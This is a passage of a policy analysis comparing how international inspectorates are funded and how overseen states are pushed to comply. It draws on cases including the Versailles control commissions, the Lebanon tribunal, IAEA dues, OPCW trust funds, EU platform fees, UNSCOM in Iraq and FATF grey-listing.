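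The US State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)* gives the commissions' final bills, which the Allies charged to Germany through the Reparation Commission's accounts.

| Commission | Cost in gold marks | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 21,834,287 | January 1927 |
| Naval | 3,814,584 | September 1924 |
| Aeronautical, with its successor committee | 3,113,680 | March 1922; successor August 1926 |
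| Total | 28,762,551 | |

This was about $7 million at the pre-war exchange rate, or less than half a gold mark per German. In 1921 the Allies set Germany's total reparations at 132 billion gold marks, about 4,600 times as much. Germany also had to pay for the armies occupying the Rhineland, which cost far more than the inspectors.

Germans still had reasons to resent the charge. Article 207 set no limit on it and gave the German government no say over how many officers came or what they spent. The bill was also in gold while the German currency was collapsing. By November 1923 one gold mark was worth about a trillion paper marks, so a politician could make even a modest expense sound absurd by quoting it in paper marks.

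In 1919, before it had paid anything under the treaty, Germany objected to losing control of its finances. According to the US State Department's *Financial clauses (Art. 248 to 263)*, it complained that the Reparation Commission would gain "complete mastery over the Reich budget" and that the treaty would destroy the German parliament's financial powers. These complaints concerned reparations, not the inspectors' expenses, and it is impossible to tell how much resentment the smaller charge caused by itself. But the Allies tied the inspectors' costs to the most hated part of the settlement by running them through the reparation accounts.

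This had practical consequences. When Germany fell behind on reparation deliveries, France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr industrial region in January 1923. The German government responded with passive resistance, and arms inspections largely stopped until 1924. According to the State Department's notes, the holders of war material had been uncooperative from the outset, so charging Germany did not create the problem, but it did not help solve it either, because Germany gained nothing by paying promptly. The military commission left only after a political agreement on the remaining disputes.

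### Lebanon's 49%

On 14 February 2005 a bomb in Beirut killed the former Lebanese prime minister Rafik Hariri and 21 others. Lebanon's government asked the UN for an international court and in early 2007 signed an agreement to create one. Most members of parliament supported it, but the speaker would not convene the chamber to ratify it. The prime minister asked the Security Council to step in, and on 30 May the Council voted ten to none, with five abstentions, to bring the agreement's terms into force under Chapter VII.

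The Special Tribunal for Lebanon therefore had more consent behind it than any other body in this comparison, though from only one side of a divided country. Lebanon would pay 49% of the tribunal's costs, and voluntary contributions from other states would cover the remaining 51%. *Security Council resolution 1757* (2007) allowed the UN Secretary-General to accept voluntary contributions to cover any shortfall in Lebanon's share, but it did not oblige anyone to make them.

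The drafters did guard against starting the court without enough money. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General submitted pursuant to Security Council resolution 1757 (2007)* (2007), the Secretary-General could not begin until he had enough cash in hand to set up the court and run it for 12 months, plus pledges for the following 24. He estimated the cost at $35 million, $45 million and $40 million for the first three years, which made Lebanon's share about $59 million. The court opened in March 2009.

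In 2011 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon indicted members of Hezbollah, the armed Shia movement, which opposed the tribunal and by then belonged to Lebanon's governing coalition. Lebanon's share of the tribunal's funding for that year was due, but the cabinet would not approve it. Prime Minister Najib Mikati threatened to resign, and Western governments warned of possible sanctions. On 30 November Mikati announced that he had sent the money. Naharnet's *Miqati Pays Lebanon's Share of STL Funds from 'Premiership's Budget'* reports that about $32 million came from a relief agency under his own office, so the cabinet did not have to vote. Hezbollah's leaders still opposed the court but avoided a confrontation over the payment (Sassine, 2011, *A Turning Tide in Lebanon*).

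The next day the country's banking association gave the relief agency $32 million, saying it wanted to protect political stability, according to Naharnet's *Association of Banks Grants Higher Relief Council $32 Million*. The banks in effect paid the state's bill. A later payment needed "exceptional approval" because a caretaker cabinet was in office, and was made in instalments.

This method of charging gave Lebanese politicians who wanted to stop the court a new chance every year. It also made the court's funding depend on Lebanon's solvency. The country defaulted on its foreign bonds in March 2020, when the tribunal's annual budget was about $67 million. The tribunal cut its budget by 37% for 2021, and the UN gave $15.5 million. *The inglorious end of the Lebanon tribunal*, a June 2021 Justice Info article, says that the UN money covered about 75% of Lebanon's shortfall. The shortfall was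 therefore about $21 million, almost exactly Lebanon's 49% share of the reduced budget, so Lebanon seems to have paid nothing.

Other donors could have saved the court but were losing patience with it. By then it had spent about $1 billion and convicted one man over the Hariri bombing. In June 2021 the judges cancelled a second trial two weeks before it was due to start. The tribunal then shrank and raised enough to finish the appeals in its main case, in which it convicted two more men in 2022. All three men were tried in their absence, and none has served any of his sentence. The tribunal closed on 31 December 2023.

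The donors could easily have afforded $21 million, so Lebanon's default did not close the court by itself. But each group of payers could cite the other's reluctance to pay, and the Council had made nobody responsible for the whole bill.

### Profits from Russia's frozen reserves

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian state assets. Roughly €210 billion of these assets are in the EU. Euroclear, a Belgian company that keeps securities for banks and governments, held €204 billion of them in September 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament*.

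When the bonds in these accounts matured, Euroclear received cash that it could not hand over. It reinvested the cash and, under its terms, owed Russia no interest. Since 2024 the EU has taken almost all the resulting profit. Firestone (2026), in *Belgium’s ‘Golden Goose’ Is Keeping Billions From Ukraine*, argues that cash created by the sanctions does not belong to Russia, and that the only legal way to take Russia's own money is to transfer it as payment toward the reparations Russia owes.

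Russia can rightly reply that it would have earned the interest itself if it had been free to move its deposits, but the difference between profits and principal still matters in law. A state may respond to another's unlawful conduct with countermeasures that would otherwise be illegal, but these should be reversible as far as possible. If Russia paid reparations, the EU could release the reserves unless it had already spent them. A central bank's property also has strong immunity from seizure by foreign courts.

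The profits are small compared with the principal. They had come to about €8 billion by November 2026, of which €3.8 billion had reached Ukraine, according to Fakti.bg's *The EU Will Keep Russian Assets Frozen Until Moscow Pays Reparations*. Future profits are meant to repay loans to Ukraine of about €45 billion, which the EU and other members of the G7 group of rich democracies agreed on in 2024. With interest, the total could reach €70 billion by 2042, according to Report.az's *EU Commission plans to keep Russian assets frozen* (2026). At €4 billion a year, the profits would take more than 17 years to cover that.

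The EU has therefore moved closer to using the frozen reserves themselves. In December 2025 its leaders considered using them to fund Ukraine, but Belgium objected to the legal and financial risk, and the EU borrowed €90 billion on the markets instead. Four member states pushed again to use the reserves in August 2026 (Euronews, *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine*, 2026). On 18 November the European Commission proposed lending Ukraine up to €45 billion more for 2027. Ukraine would repay the loan principal only after receiving reparations, and the EU would reserve the right to use the frozen assets to repay the loan. As of late November, EU governments and the European Parliament had yet to approve the plan. For now, the EU budget carries the risk that Russia never pays reparations.

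Russia has responded by pursuing Euroclear in its own courts. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay the Bank of Russia 18.2 trillion roubles, about $250 billion, and Euroclear lost two appeals. Freedom Bunker's *Moscow Threatens ‘Painful Response’ If Europe Seizes Russian Assets* (2026) reports that Euroclear rejects the court's jurisdiction and has sued in Belgium to block enforcement. The Bank of Russia could still try to seize Euroclear's assets in countries such as China or Kazakhstan. In October Euroclear put the cost of Russian countermeasures at €233 million, about two-thirds of it legal fees.

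Separate bodies are working out what Russia owes. The Register of Damage, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, records claims from people, companies and the Ukrainian state. An International Claims Commission in The Hague will decide the claims once 25 ratifications bring its founding convention into force. By mid-September 2026 nine states and the EU had ratified, according to European Pravda's *Нидерланды ратифицировали конвенцию о компенсационной комиссии для Украины* (2026). In late November Ukraine's foreign minister said the commission needed 13 more, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Special Tribunal on Russian aggression needs 6 more ratifications to launch* reports. Russia has not joined, and the commission will have no power to make it pay. Unlike the UN Compensation Commission, which had Iraq's oil money to distribute, the new commission may issue awards for years without a fund to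 pay them.

The Russian money is for compensation and aid. None of it pays for inspecting Russia, so it is a poor precedent for funding an inspectorate. As in Iraq's case, liability for war damage does not cover the cost of inspection, so a sponsor that wants to charge the overseen state for it needs a separate rule such as Article 207.

### When charging worked

Charging the overseen state raised money reliably when the collectors could get to it before the government did. The Ottoman debt council sold salt itself, and Euroclear already held Russia's cash. Lebanon's government, by contrast, had to approve a payment every year to a court that some of its own ministers wanted to close. In practice, a percentage written into a Security Council resolution was little more reliable than a voluntary contribution.

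Charging a state through its assets abroad may work only once, because governments that expect trouble can move their reserves before anyone freezes them. Euroclear told the European Parliament in November that market participants were already questioning how well Europe protects assets. Taxes on salt or cargo are harder to move, but collecting them takes people on the ground and usually the threat of force, so no outside body is going to collect them in a nuclear power.

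The overseen state also needed a reason to keep allowing the payments. The Ottoman Empire got its debt cut, access to new loans and later a share of rising tax revenue. Greece got loans, and Iraq got food and medicine. Germany got nothing in exchange for paying its inspectors. The size of the charge seems to have mattered less, since Germany's was tiny and created no goodwill, while the Ottoman government gave up several of its main taxes and cooperated.

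The debt commissions' job was to collect money, so they succeeded in any year they were paid in full. Payment can't show whether an inspectorate has succeeded, because the state can pay and still conceal weapons. Germany, for example, could pay its inspectors' entire bill and still hide rifles from them.

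## Paying from member states, donors or fees

The Allies billed Germany for inspecting it, but most international inspectorates cannot bill the states they inspect. Their members pay dues, and some governments donate more. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state does pay, but under a rule it accepted when it joined. The European Union charges some of the companies it supervises. Under each arrangement, a payer can withhold money, which gives the body a reason to keep that payer content.

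### Dues, and the two states that pay almost half of them

Assessed contributions are based on a scale that gives each member a percentage of the budget. The UN General Assembly bases its scale for 2025–27 on capacity to pay. The calculation starts with each state's share of world income and lowers the figure for states with heavy debts or low income per head. No state pays less than 0.001% or more than 22%, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01%. The upper limit helps only the United States, whose share of world income is above 22%.

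The IAEA adjusts UN assessment rates for its own membership. Its *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025), which proposes the dues for 2026, raises the US rate from the UN's 22% to 25% and multiplies most other members' UN rates by about 0.962. This lowers China's rate from 20% to 19.2%. Together the two countries would owe slightly more than 44% of the regular budget, which commentators round to 45%.

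Published accounts differ on the amount. In September 2026 the former Australian diplomat John Tilemann and his co-author John Carlson wrote that the two countries account for 45% of the annual budget, "roughly $250 million". The summary printed above their column, The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources*, gives $250 million as the whole budget. The agency bills in two currencies, and its dues for 2026 come to €377.9 million plus $61.1 million. At between $1.15 and $1.20 to the euro, that is about $500 million, and 45% of it is $223–232 million, so the $250 million is the two countries' share, rounded up.

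Each of the IAEA's 180 members has one vote, and budget decisions need two-thirds of those present and voting, according to the statute as reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Together, the United States and China pay almost half the dues but have only two votes. A government that is outvoted on the budget can still decline to pay its share.

The penalty for not paying dues is mild. Under Article XIX of the statute, quoted by the IAEA (2024), a member loses its vote once its arrears reach its dues for the preceding two years. The other members can let it keep voting if the failure to pay was beyond its control. Together, the United States and China could withhold nearly 90% of a year's budget before either lost its vote.

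The UN has a similar rule for the General Assembly. The Soviet Union refused to pay for peacekeeping in the Middle East and the Congo. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that these costs were expenses of the organisation, which all members had to share. By 1964 the Soviet Union owed enough to lose its vote, but the Assembly avoided enforcing the rule by going almost an entire session without voting. In 1965 the United States stopped pressing for enforcement, and reserved the right to withhold money itself if it had strong reasons. The rule does not apply to votes in the Security Council, so a permanent member that pays nothing keeps its veto.

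### The IAEA's cash crisis

The IAEA had already run short of money in September 2023, when its director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that within a month he might be unable to pay salaries, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. At the time 44% of members were in arrears, and The Japan Times (2023) named the United States and China as the biggest debtors. The money then arrived, and unpaid dues at the end of 2024 were €48.8 million, or 11.5% of that year's assessment, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025).

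The next shortage was worse. By May 2026 members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment, according to *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) from the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS. In June Grossi told the agency's board that he could cover operations only until mid-August. The EU complained in the EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) that more than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid. The agency was still short when its members met in September. In October, Stricker (2026) noted in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had itself described the two agencies affected as directly advancing American security.

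China and the United States both pay late, but China seems more likely to pay in the end. China paid its 2025 UN dues in full on 29 October of that year, while the United States had still not paid in late November, according to AZERTAC (2025). At the UN's food agency, China had paid all its euro dues for 2026 and about 60% of its dollar dues by the end of August, while the United States had paid nothing for the year and owed more than a year's dues from before, according to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026). An agency can borrow or postpone spending to get through a late payment if it knows that the money is coming, but no reserve will cover a refusal to pay for long. In January 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wrote to members that some governments had "formally announced" decisions not to pay, as Macao News' *The UN is on the verge of financial collapse* reports.

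The IAEA's members have discussed a larger cash reserve. A proposal in the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) would raise it to one-twelfth of the agency's regular budget, or about €36 million, enough for a month. Unpaid dues in May were more than three times that amount.

Financial rules can also make a shortage worse. When the UN spent less than its budget, it had to credit the difference to its members, even if it underspent only because some of them had not paid. Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) reports that the UN dropped this rule in June 2026, after ending 2025 with a record $1.6 billion in unpaid assessments. The founders of a new inspectorate should check their draft for a similar rule, because it seems prudent until a large member stops paying.

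### What large payers get for their money

Tilemann and Carlson call the late payments bullying and worry that they will influence the agency's priorities. Such influence is hard to see in the IAEA's findings. In March 2003 its director general told the Security Council that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases in Niger were forgeries. This embarrassed the United States, which was paying a quarter of the agency's dues and was about to invade Iraq partly on the basis of such claims.

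There is better evidence of pressure on the people in charge. In April 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. It accused him of mismanagement, but he believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have meant inspections. The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget, and American officials had raised the possibility of withholding that money. Members dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstaining. An international labour tribunal later found the dismissal unlawful, but he had already been replaced.

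In August 2026, Grossi told an audience in Washington that he did not find the American decision to withhold or delay UN payments "illogical", although he added that dues were an obligation. TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors* also mentions that he was running for UN Secretary-General, a post that an American veto could deny him. He may have been sincere, but someone designing an inspectorate would not want its head to depend on its largest debtor for his next job.

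Some governments withhold only the part of their dues that pays for work they dislike. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let it identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Until then its own investigators had established only whether somebody had used them. Russia, Syria's ally, voted against, arguing that only the Security Council could assign blame, and has refused to pay for the team that identifies those responsible. The team carried on, and in April 2020 it held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks. Russia owed only about 2.4% of the OPCW's dues, so its refusal had little financial effect. The same refusal by the United States would leave a shortfall nine times as large.

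Russia's legal argument has some basis, since a state that joins a treaty does not obviously agree to fund whatever a later majority adds to it. But the International Court answered in 1962 that members share the organisation's expenses, including those they voted against. If each member paid only for the budget items it supported, dues would in effect be voluntary. Democracies also pay less than they owe. The United States owed 26.94% of UN peacekeeping costs in the period covered by the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues*, but Congress had capped payments at 25%.

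### Gifts with instructions attached

For decades the main Western contributors have tried to hold down the regular budgets of international organisations. Under "zero nominal growth", a budget stays the same in cash, so inflation reduces its real value every year. Tilemann and Carlson describe how governments at the IAEA kept insisting on a small regular budget and then paid extra for the programmes they considered vital.

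These voluntary contributions came to €258.6 million in 2024, compared with €423.3 million in dues, according to the IAEA. They fell by 11.7% from the previous year, while revenue from dues rose by 2%. Contributions for helping Ukraine fell by €23.2 million, though the war had not ended. A donor that stops giving breaks no rule and owes no arrears, so the agency has little ground for complaint.

Earmarking, where a donor ties its gift to a particular purpose, also takes decisions away from the members as a whole. OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, a US budget file, allots $95 million to the IAEA in an account separate from US dues. This money, which has been allotted but not necessarily paid, equals about three-quarters of the dues the United States owes for 2026. A government that paid the $95 million and withheld its dues would replace a programme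 that 180 states had agreed on with one it had chosen itself.

In July 2026 Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) made a related complaint, that inspections take "most" of the IAEA's regular budget and leave technical help for developing countries dependent on donors. It was wrong about the budget, since inspections account for 39% of the dues for 2026, but largely right about the technical help. Many states joined for help with power stations and cancer treatment, and they can reasonably ask why this part of the bargain relies so heavily on gifts.

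Inspections can also depend on donations. In August 2015, weeks after Iran signed its nuclear agreement with six powers, the IAEA's director general told members that the money for monitoring Iran would run out by the end of September. The monitoring cost €800,000 a month, and the governments that had negotiated the agreement had not arranged to pay for it.

Voluntary funding suits a short job that many governments want done, and the removal of Syria's chemical weapons is the best example. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta on 21 August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes. In September Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its arsenal. The OPCW set up trust funds, and the one for destroying the weapons took in about €50 million. As with the inspectors in Iraq, much of the help came in kind. Danish and Norwegian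 ships carried the chemicals out of Syria, with Russian and Chinese warships among the escorts, and the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes that Syria had declared left in June 2014. An American vessel neutralised about 600 tonnes at sea, and plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States destroyed most of the rest.

Hardly anyone accused the donors of buying a result, because Russia and the United States wanted the same result. That changed when the OPCW began to investigate attacks inside Syria. A later trust fund, financed mostly by Western governments, supported this work, and Russia and Syria dismissed the findings as serving the donors. Earmarked money seems to do little harm to a body's independence while the main powers agree on the task, but once they disagree, critics use the list of donors to dispute the findings, however careful the investigators were.

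Donors also prefer work with a clear end. Shipping declared chemicals out of Syria had a price, a deadline and results that could be photographed. The search for undeclared chemicals had none of these, and in April 2017 a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. A body that relies on donations will be tempted to propose projects that donors like and to report them finished on time.

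### Making the possessor pay

Under the convention, Syria should have paid for all of this itself. Article IV requires each member to pay to destroy its own chemical weapons. It must also pay for the OPCW's verification of their storage and destruction, unless the organisation's Executive Council decides otherwise. Article V sets the same rules for chemical weapons factories.

This rule resembles what the Security Council did to Iraq in Resolution 699, except that the state has agreed to it in advance by treaty. It applies to every possessor, including the United States and Russia, so it avoids the charge of selective treatment that Iraq's foreign minister made in 1991. The United States finished destroying its stockpile in July 2023 at a cost of about $40 billion, and inspectors' expenses were trivial by comparison.

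An inspected state can still leave the inspectors short of money by paying late. In its first years the OPCW relied on reimbursements from possessor states for part of its annual income, and it had to cut back inspections in 2001 because they came in slowly. The amounts were small for the states that owed them but significant for the OPCW. It would have been safer to collect a deposit before each year's inspections and settle the difference afterwards.

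A state that expects to pay for destroying its weapons has one more reason not to build them, but once it has them, it also has a reason to delay destruction or declare less than it owns. Russia inherited the world's largest declared stockpile when it could barely pay its soldiers, and Western governments, above all the United States, paid for a good part of the destruction. The United States also paid for the destruction of Albania's much smaller stock. Syria was therefore not the first exception to the rule that possessors pay, though it was a more extreme one.

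Syria told the OPCW that it could not afford the work. It was fighting a civil war and had lost most of its oil income, so there was little revenue for anyone to intercept. The timetable mattered more, because the Security Council and the OPCW wanted the weapons gone by mid-2014, before the front lines moved or the government changed its mind, and arguing over the bill would have used up much of that time. Moving the chemicals abroad also required a special decision by the Council, in Resolution 2118, because the convention forbids its members to transfer chemical weapons to anyone. Having taken control of the weapons from Syria, the sponsors would have found it hard to insist that it choose and pay the contractors.

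This leniency lets the next possessor plead poverty too, but it was still justified. €50 million is very little for removing 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from a war zone, and a state that joins under threat of bombing has not given the free consent that makes the possessor-pays rule fair.

### Charging the industry

Companies can pay instead of governments. The European Commission has charged companies for supervision since 2023 under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on harmful and illegal content online. It supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and recovers the cost from their owners. The first annual fee was meant to raise about €45 million.

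The Commission estimates its costs for the coming year and divides them among the companies, mainly by number of users. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year. A company with a net income of €60 billion would pay at most €30 million, and one that made a loss would pay nothing, leaving its share to the others. Because the total is based on the estimated cost of the work, the fee cannot produce a surplus like the one that built up for Iraq's inspectors.

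Meta and TikTok both sued, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on their fees because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The judges left the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct this. The companies had also objected that the cap on fees exempts unprofitable rivals. This is a fair complaint about a charge for supervision, since a platform that loses money is no cheaper to supervise.

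A company cannot legally withhold this fee, and no government has to approve it each year. But the regulator may become dependent on the industry it regulates. If its income depends on how many licences it grants, it will be reluctant to refuse one. The problem is worse in shipping, where shipowners choose and pay the private societies that certify their vessels as seaworthy, and an owner who finds one society too strict can try another. Companies that pay a regulator should have no say over who inspects them, and the regulator's income should not fall when it refuses a licence.

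The EU can collect its fee because its law binds companies that do business in its market, including American and Chinese ones whose governments never agreed to the fee. The Trump administration has denounced European digital rules as an attack on American firms and threatened tariffs in response. An ordinary international organisation lacks even this much power over companies, so its member states would have to collect the fee for it, as they would with a levy on AI chips. A member could then withhold the proceeds, much as it now withholds its dues.

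| Source | Predictability | Independence | Incentive effects | Main legitimacy objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | Good until a large member pays late or stops | Large payers can put pressure on senior staff | Reluctance to offend the biggest payers; little penalty for late payment | Members must fund work they voted against |
| Voluntary contributions | Poor, since donors may stop at any time | Weak if donors choose the task and disagree with others about it | Preference for short, visible jobs | Donors appear to buy the findings |
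| Possessor pays, by prior consent | Depends on one state's solvency and promptness | Fairly strong if the state pays before inspections start | Deters building weapons, but rewards delay and concealment afterwards | Poor states may be unable to afford disarmament |
| Industry fees | Good while firms stay profitable and within reach | Strong if firms cannot choose their inspector | Reluctance to shrink the industry that pays | Firms' home governments may never have agreed |
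| Coerced revenue | Rises and falls with the state's income and its willingness to earn it | Free of donors, but not of the powers that control the account | Little reason to economise or to finish | The population pays without having agreed |

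## Getting the overseen state to comply

Even a fully funded inspectorate depends on the overseen state to let inspectors in, hand over records and give up what it has hidden. Sponsors have tried to secure this cooperation with inducements, rights of entry, promises to lift sanctions, exclusion from markets and bombing.

### Inducements

The mildest method is to reward the state for each step it takes. In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production at Yongbyon, and the United States promised to arrange two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. IAEA inspectors watched the frozen plant for eight years. The reactors fell far behind schedule, and in October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The fuel deliveries stopped, and by the end of the year North Korea had expelled the inspectors.

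Inducements fail when a state wants the forbidden weapon more than the reward, or doubts that the reward will arrive. They also favour governments that have a weapons programme to give up, since countries without one are not offered rewards such as free reactors.

A state's goals can change with its rulers. Syria left the IAEA's questions about a suspected reactor unanswered for years under Bashar al-Assad. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The new government needed foreign recognition and an end to sanctions, and it let inspectors visit the sites. Farrey (2026), speaking for Britain in *Syria*, credited the new government with significant steps on issues that had been open for fifteen years.

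### Rights of entry

UNSCOM had the right to enter any site in Iraq without notice, copy documents, interview officials and fly its own aircraft, but its inspectors were unarmed and Iraqi soldiers controlled entry to the sites.

In June 1991 Iraq shut nuclear inspectors out of a military camp. They tracked equipment from the camp to another site and photographed trucks carrying calutrons, machines for enriching uranium, while soldiers fired over their heads. In September Iraq held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team had found papers on a nuclear-weapons programme and would not give them back. In July 1992 inspectors waited outside the agriculture ministry for 17 days and left after a man tried to stab one of them. Another team later got in and found nothing. Each refusal suggested where to look, but it also gave Iraq time to move things.

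Some disputes ended in compromise. In 1996 UNSCOM accepted special procedures for sites that Iraq called sensitive, and in February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, agreed that diplomats would accompany inspectors into eight presidential compounds. These bargains got inspectors into some sites, but they also showed Iraq that it could win exceptions by holding out.

Even unrestricted entry would have been of limited use without honest declarations. *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999) conveys UNSCOM's own account of its work. Under the Security Council's plan, Iraq would disclose everything, UNSCOM would check the disclosures, and Iraq's forbidden weapons would then go under supervision. By its own admission, Iraq decided in 1991 to limit its disclosures and keep some of the weapons. It then secretly destroyed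 large quantities of them, so the inspectors had to dig up fragments to find out how many there had been.

To work out what was missing, UNSCOM drew up what it called a material balance. For each type of weapon, the number remaining should be

remaining = imported + produced − used − destroyed.

One wrong figure can make the whole calculation wrong. In July 1998 an inspector found a document on Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s, and Iraqi officials took it from her. According to UNSCOM, it indicated that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared. If so, that many more bombs could have remained in 1991 than UNSCOM had assumed.

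UNSCOM still supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents, and accounted for all but two of the 819 Scud missiles Iraq had imported. As The Conversation describes, inspectors also tracked equipment from the air and tested samples for traces of weapons work. But documents Iraq released after Hussein Kamel's defection in August 1995 showed that Iraq had badly misled the inspectors for four years. UNSCOM had to withdraw favourable conclusions it had reached by taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

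### The promise to lift the oil embargo

Under paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, the embargo on Iraqi exports, including oil, would lapse once the Council agreed that Iraq had done everything required on weapons. A separate paragraph covered sales to Iraq, for which the Council would also consider the government's general conduct and its compliance with other resolutions. The offer on oil was fairly specific, but it had a large gap because any permanent member could block the Council from agreeing that Iraq had complied.

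American leaders undermined the offer almost immediately. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he did not want the sanctions lifted while Saddam Hussein was in power. In *Policy Speech on Iraq*, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright (1997) rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. She wanted Iraq to comply with every relevant resolution. She also said the evidence was overwhelming that Saddam Hussein's intentions would "never be peaceful", and that a change of government could change American policy.

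Iraq's ambassador replied the next day in a letter that quoted paragraph 22, published as the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1997). He was right that Albright's conditions went beyond those for lifting the oil embargo. In February 1998, after Iraq had accepted Annan's compromise, the US government said it would block any easing of sanctions even if Iraq kept to the deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Albright Says Iraq Deal Satisfies Main U.S. Goals*.

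A simple condition shows what such statements do to a government's incentives. Let *L* be the value of sanctions relief to the government and *C* the cost of full disclosure, including any weapons it loses and the weakness it reveals to its enemies. Let *p* be the chance of relief if it discloses everything, and *q* the chance if it keeps hiding things. It gains by disclosing only if

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *C*.

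Sponsors often respond to defiance with harsher sanctions, which raise *L*. But if they have made clear that disclosure will not bring relief, *p* is no greater than *q*, and no increase in *L* will make disclosure worthwhile.

Disclosure could even make things worse for Iraq. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that new revelations made sanctions relief unlikely, while continued denial also prevented it. Iraq's leaders also could not be sure that their subordinates were following orders, which economists call a principal-agent problem. An official who had kept documents, for example, might not obey an order to hand them over for fear of being punished for having kept them.

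The United States had reasons for its position. Saddam Hussein had started two wars and used poison gas, and Albright argued that he would resume his weapons programmes once sanctions and inspections ended. American statements did not start Iraq's concealment either, since its first declaration, in April 1991, was already false. But after 1997, promising relief from sanctions could no longer do much to end the concealment.

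Sponsors who want such a promise to work should divide the relief into stages and tie each stage to a condition that inspectors can certify. Each stage should take effect unless the Council votes to stop it, so that a single permanent member cannot block relief the state has earned. Sponsors who would grant relief only to a new government should not expect the current one to disarm.

### Market exclusion

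The embargo on Iraq punished one state for what it had done. Market exclusion can apply the same rule to every outsider.

Under Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, parties had to stop importing the listed ozone-destroying chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them by 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. They considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, but decided this was impractical. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the same limits as parties.

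Each new member made staying out more expensive, so a government that expected most others to join had good reason to join too. Members also gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out the chemicals, and in 1990 created a fund, with up to $240 million for its first three years, to help them switch. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund had been agreed, so it is hard to say how much the trade rules contributed. Affordable substitutes also helped. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

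Membership did not guarantee compliance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which members should have stopped producing by 2010, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted. A trade ban on outsiders could not prevent a violation inside a member state. Scientists noticed this one because the gas spreads through the atmosphere, but a secret AI training run would leave no such trace, which is a problem for proposals to enforce AI rules by denying chips to outsiders.

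The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989, exerts similar pressure without a treaty. It sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and teams of officials from other countries assess how well each state meets them. A state with serious weaknesses usually gets a year to correct them. If it makes too little progress, the FATF puts it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring and agrees a plan of reforms with it. The state comes off the list after assessors visit and confirm that it has carried out the reforms. The FATF also asks governments to take countermeasures against a few countries, including North Korea and Iran.

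Many banks become more cautious about doing business with grey-listed countries, even though the FATF does not tell them to stop, because checking customers there costs money and a mistake can lead to a large fine. The pressure therefore comes from thousands of private decisions, which no government can veto and the FATF cannot easily control.

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated the effect in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, using data on 89 developing and emerging economies from 2000 to 2017. Listed countries may already be less attractive to investors, so simply comparing them with unlisted countries would mislead. Because capital flows have too many possible influences to choose among by hand, Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to select the most relevant control variables, then estimated the effect of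 listing with those held constant.

Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after grey-listing, which would be $3.8 billion for a country with a GDP of $50 billion. Foreign direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other flows, such as bank loans, by 3.6%. These three figures add up to more than 7.6% because each was estimated separately.

The effect is surprisingly large for a list that imposes no sanctions. The method can adjust only for influences that appear in the data, so a political crisis that both worried investors and delayed reforms could account for some of the fall. In 2016, Matthew Collin and colleagues found that grey-listed countries received 7–10% fewer international payments. That also points to a real cost, though the two figures are not directly comparable because they measure different things.

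Neither result shows that listing reduces money laundering. The FATF says that most countries it has publicly identified later made the required reforms and left the process, so listing seems to change laws and institutions. But a government can pass a law to satisfy the assessors and then enforce it weakly. North Korea and Iran have stayed on the more severe list for years because their governments value other things more than ordinary access to banks.

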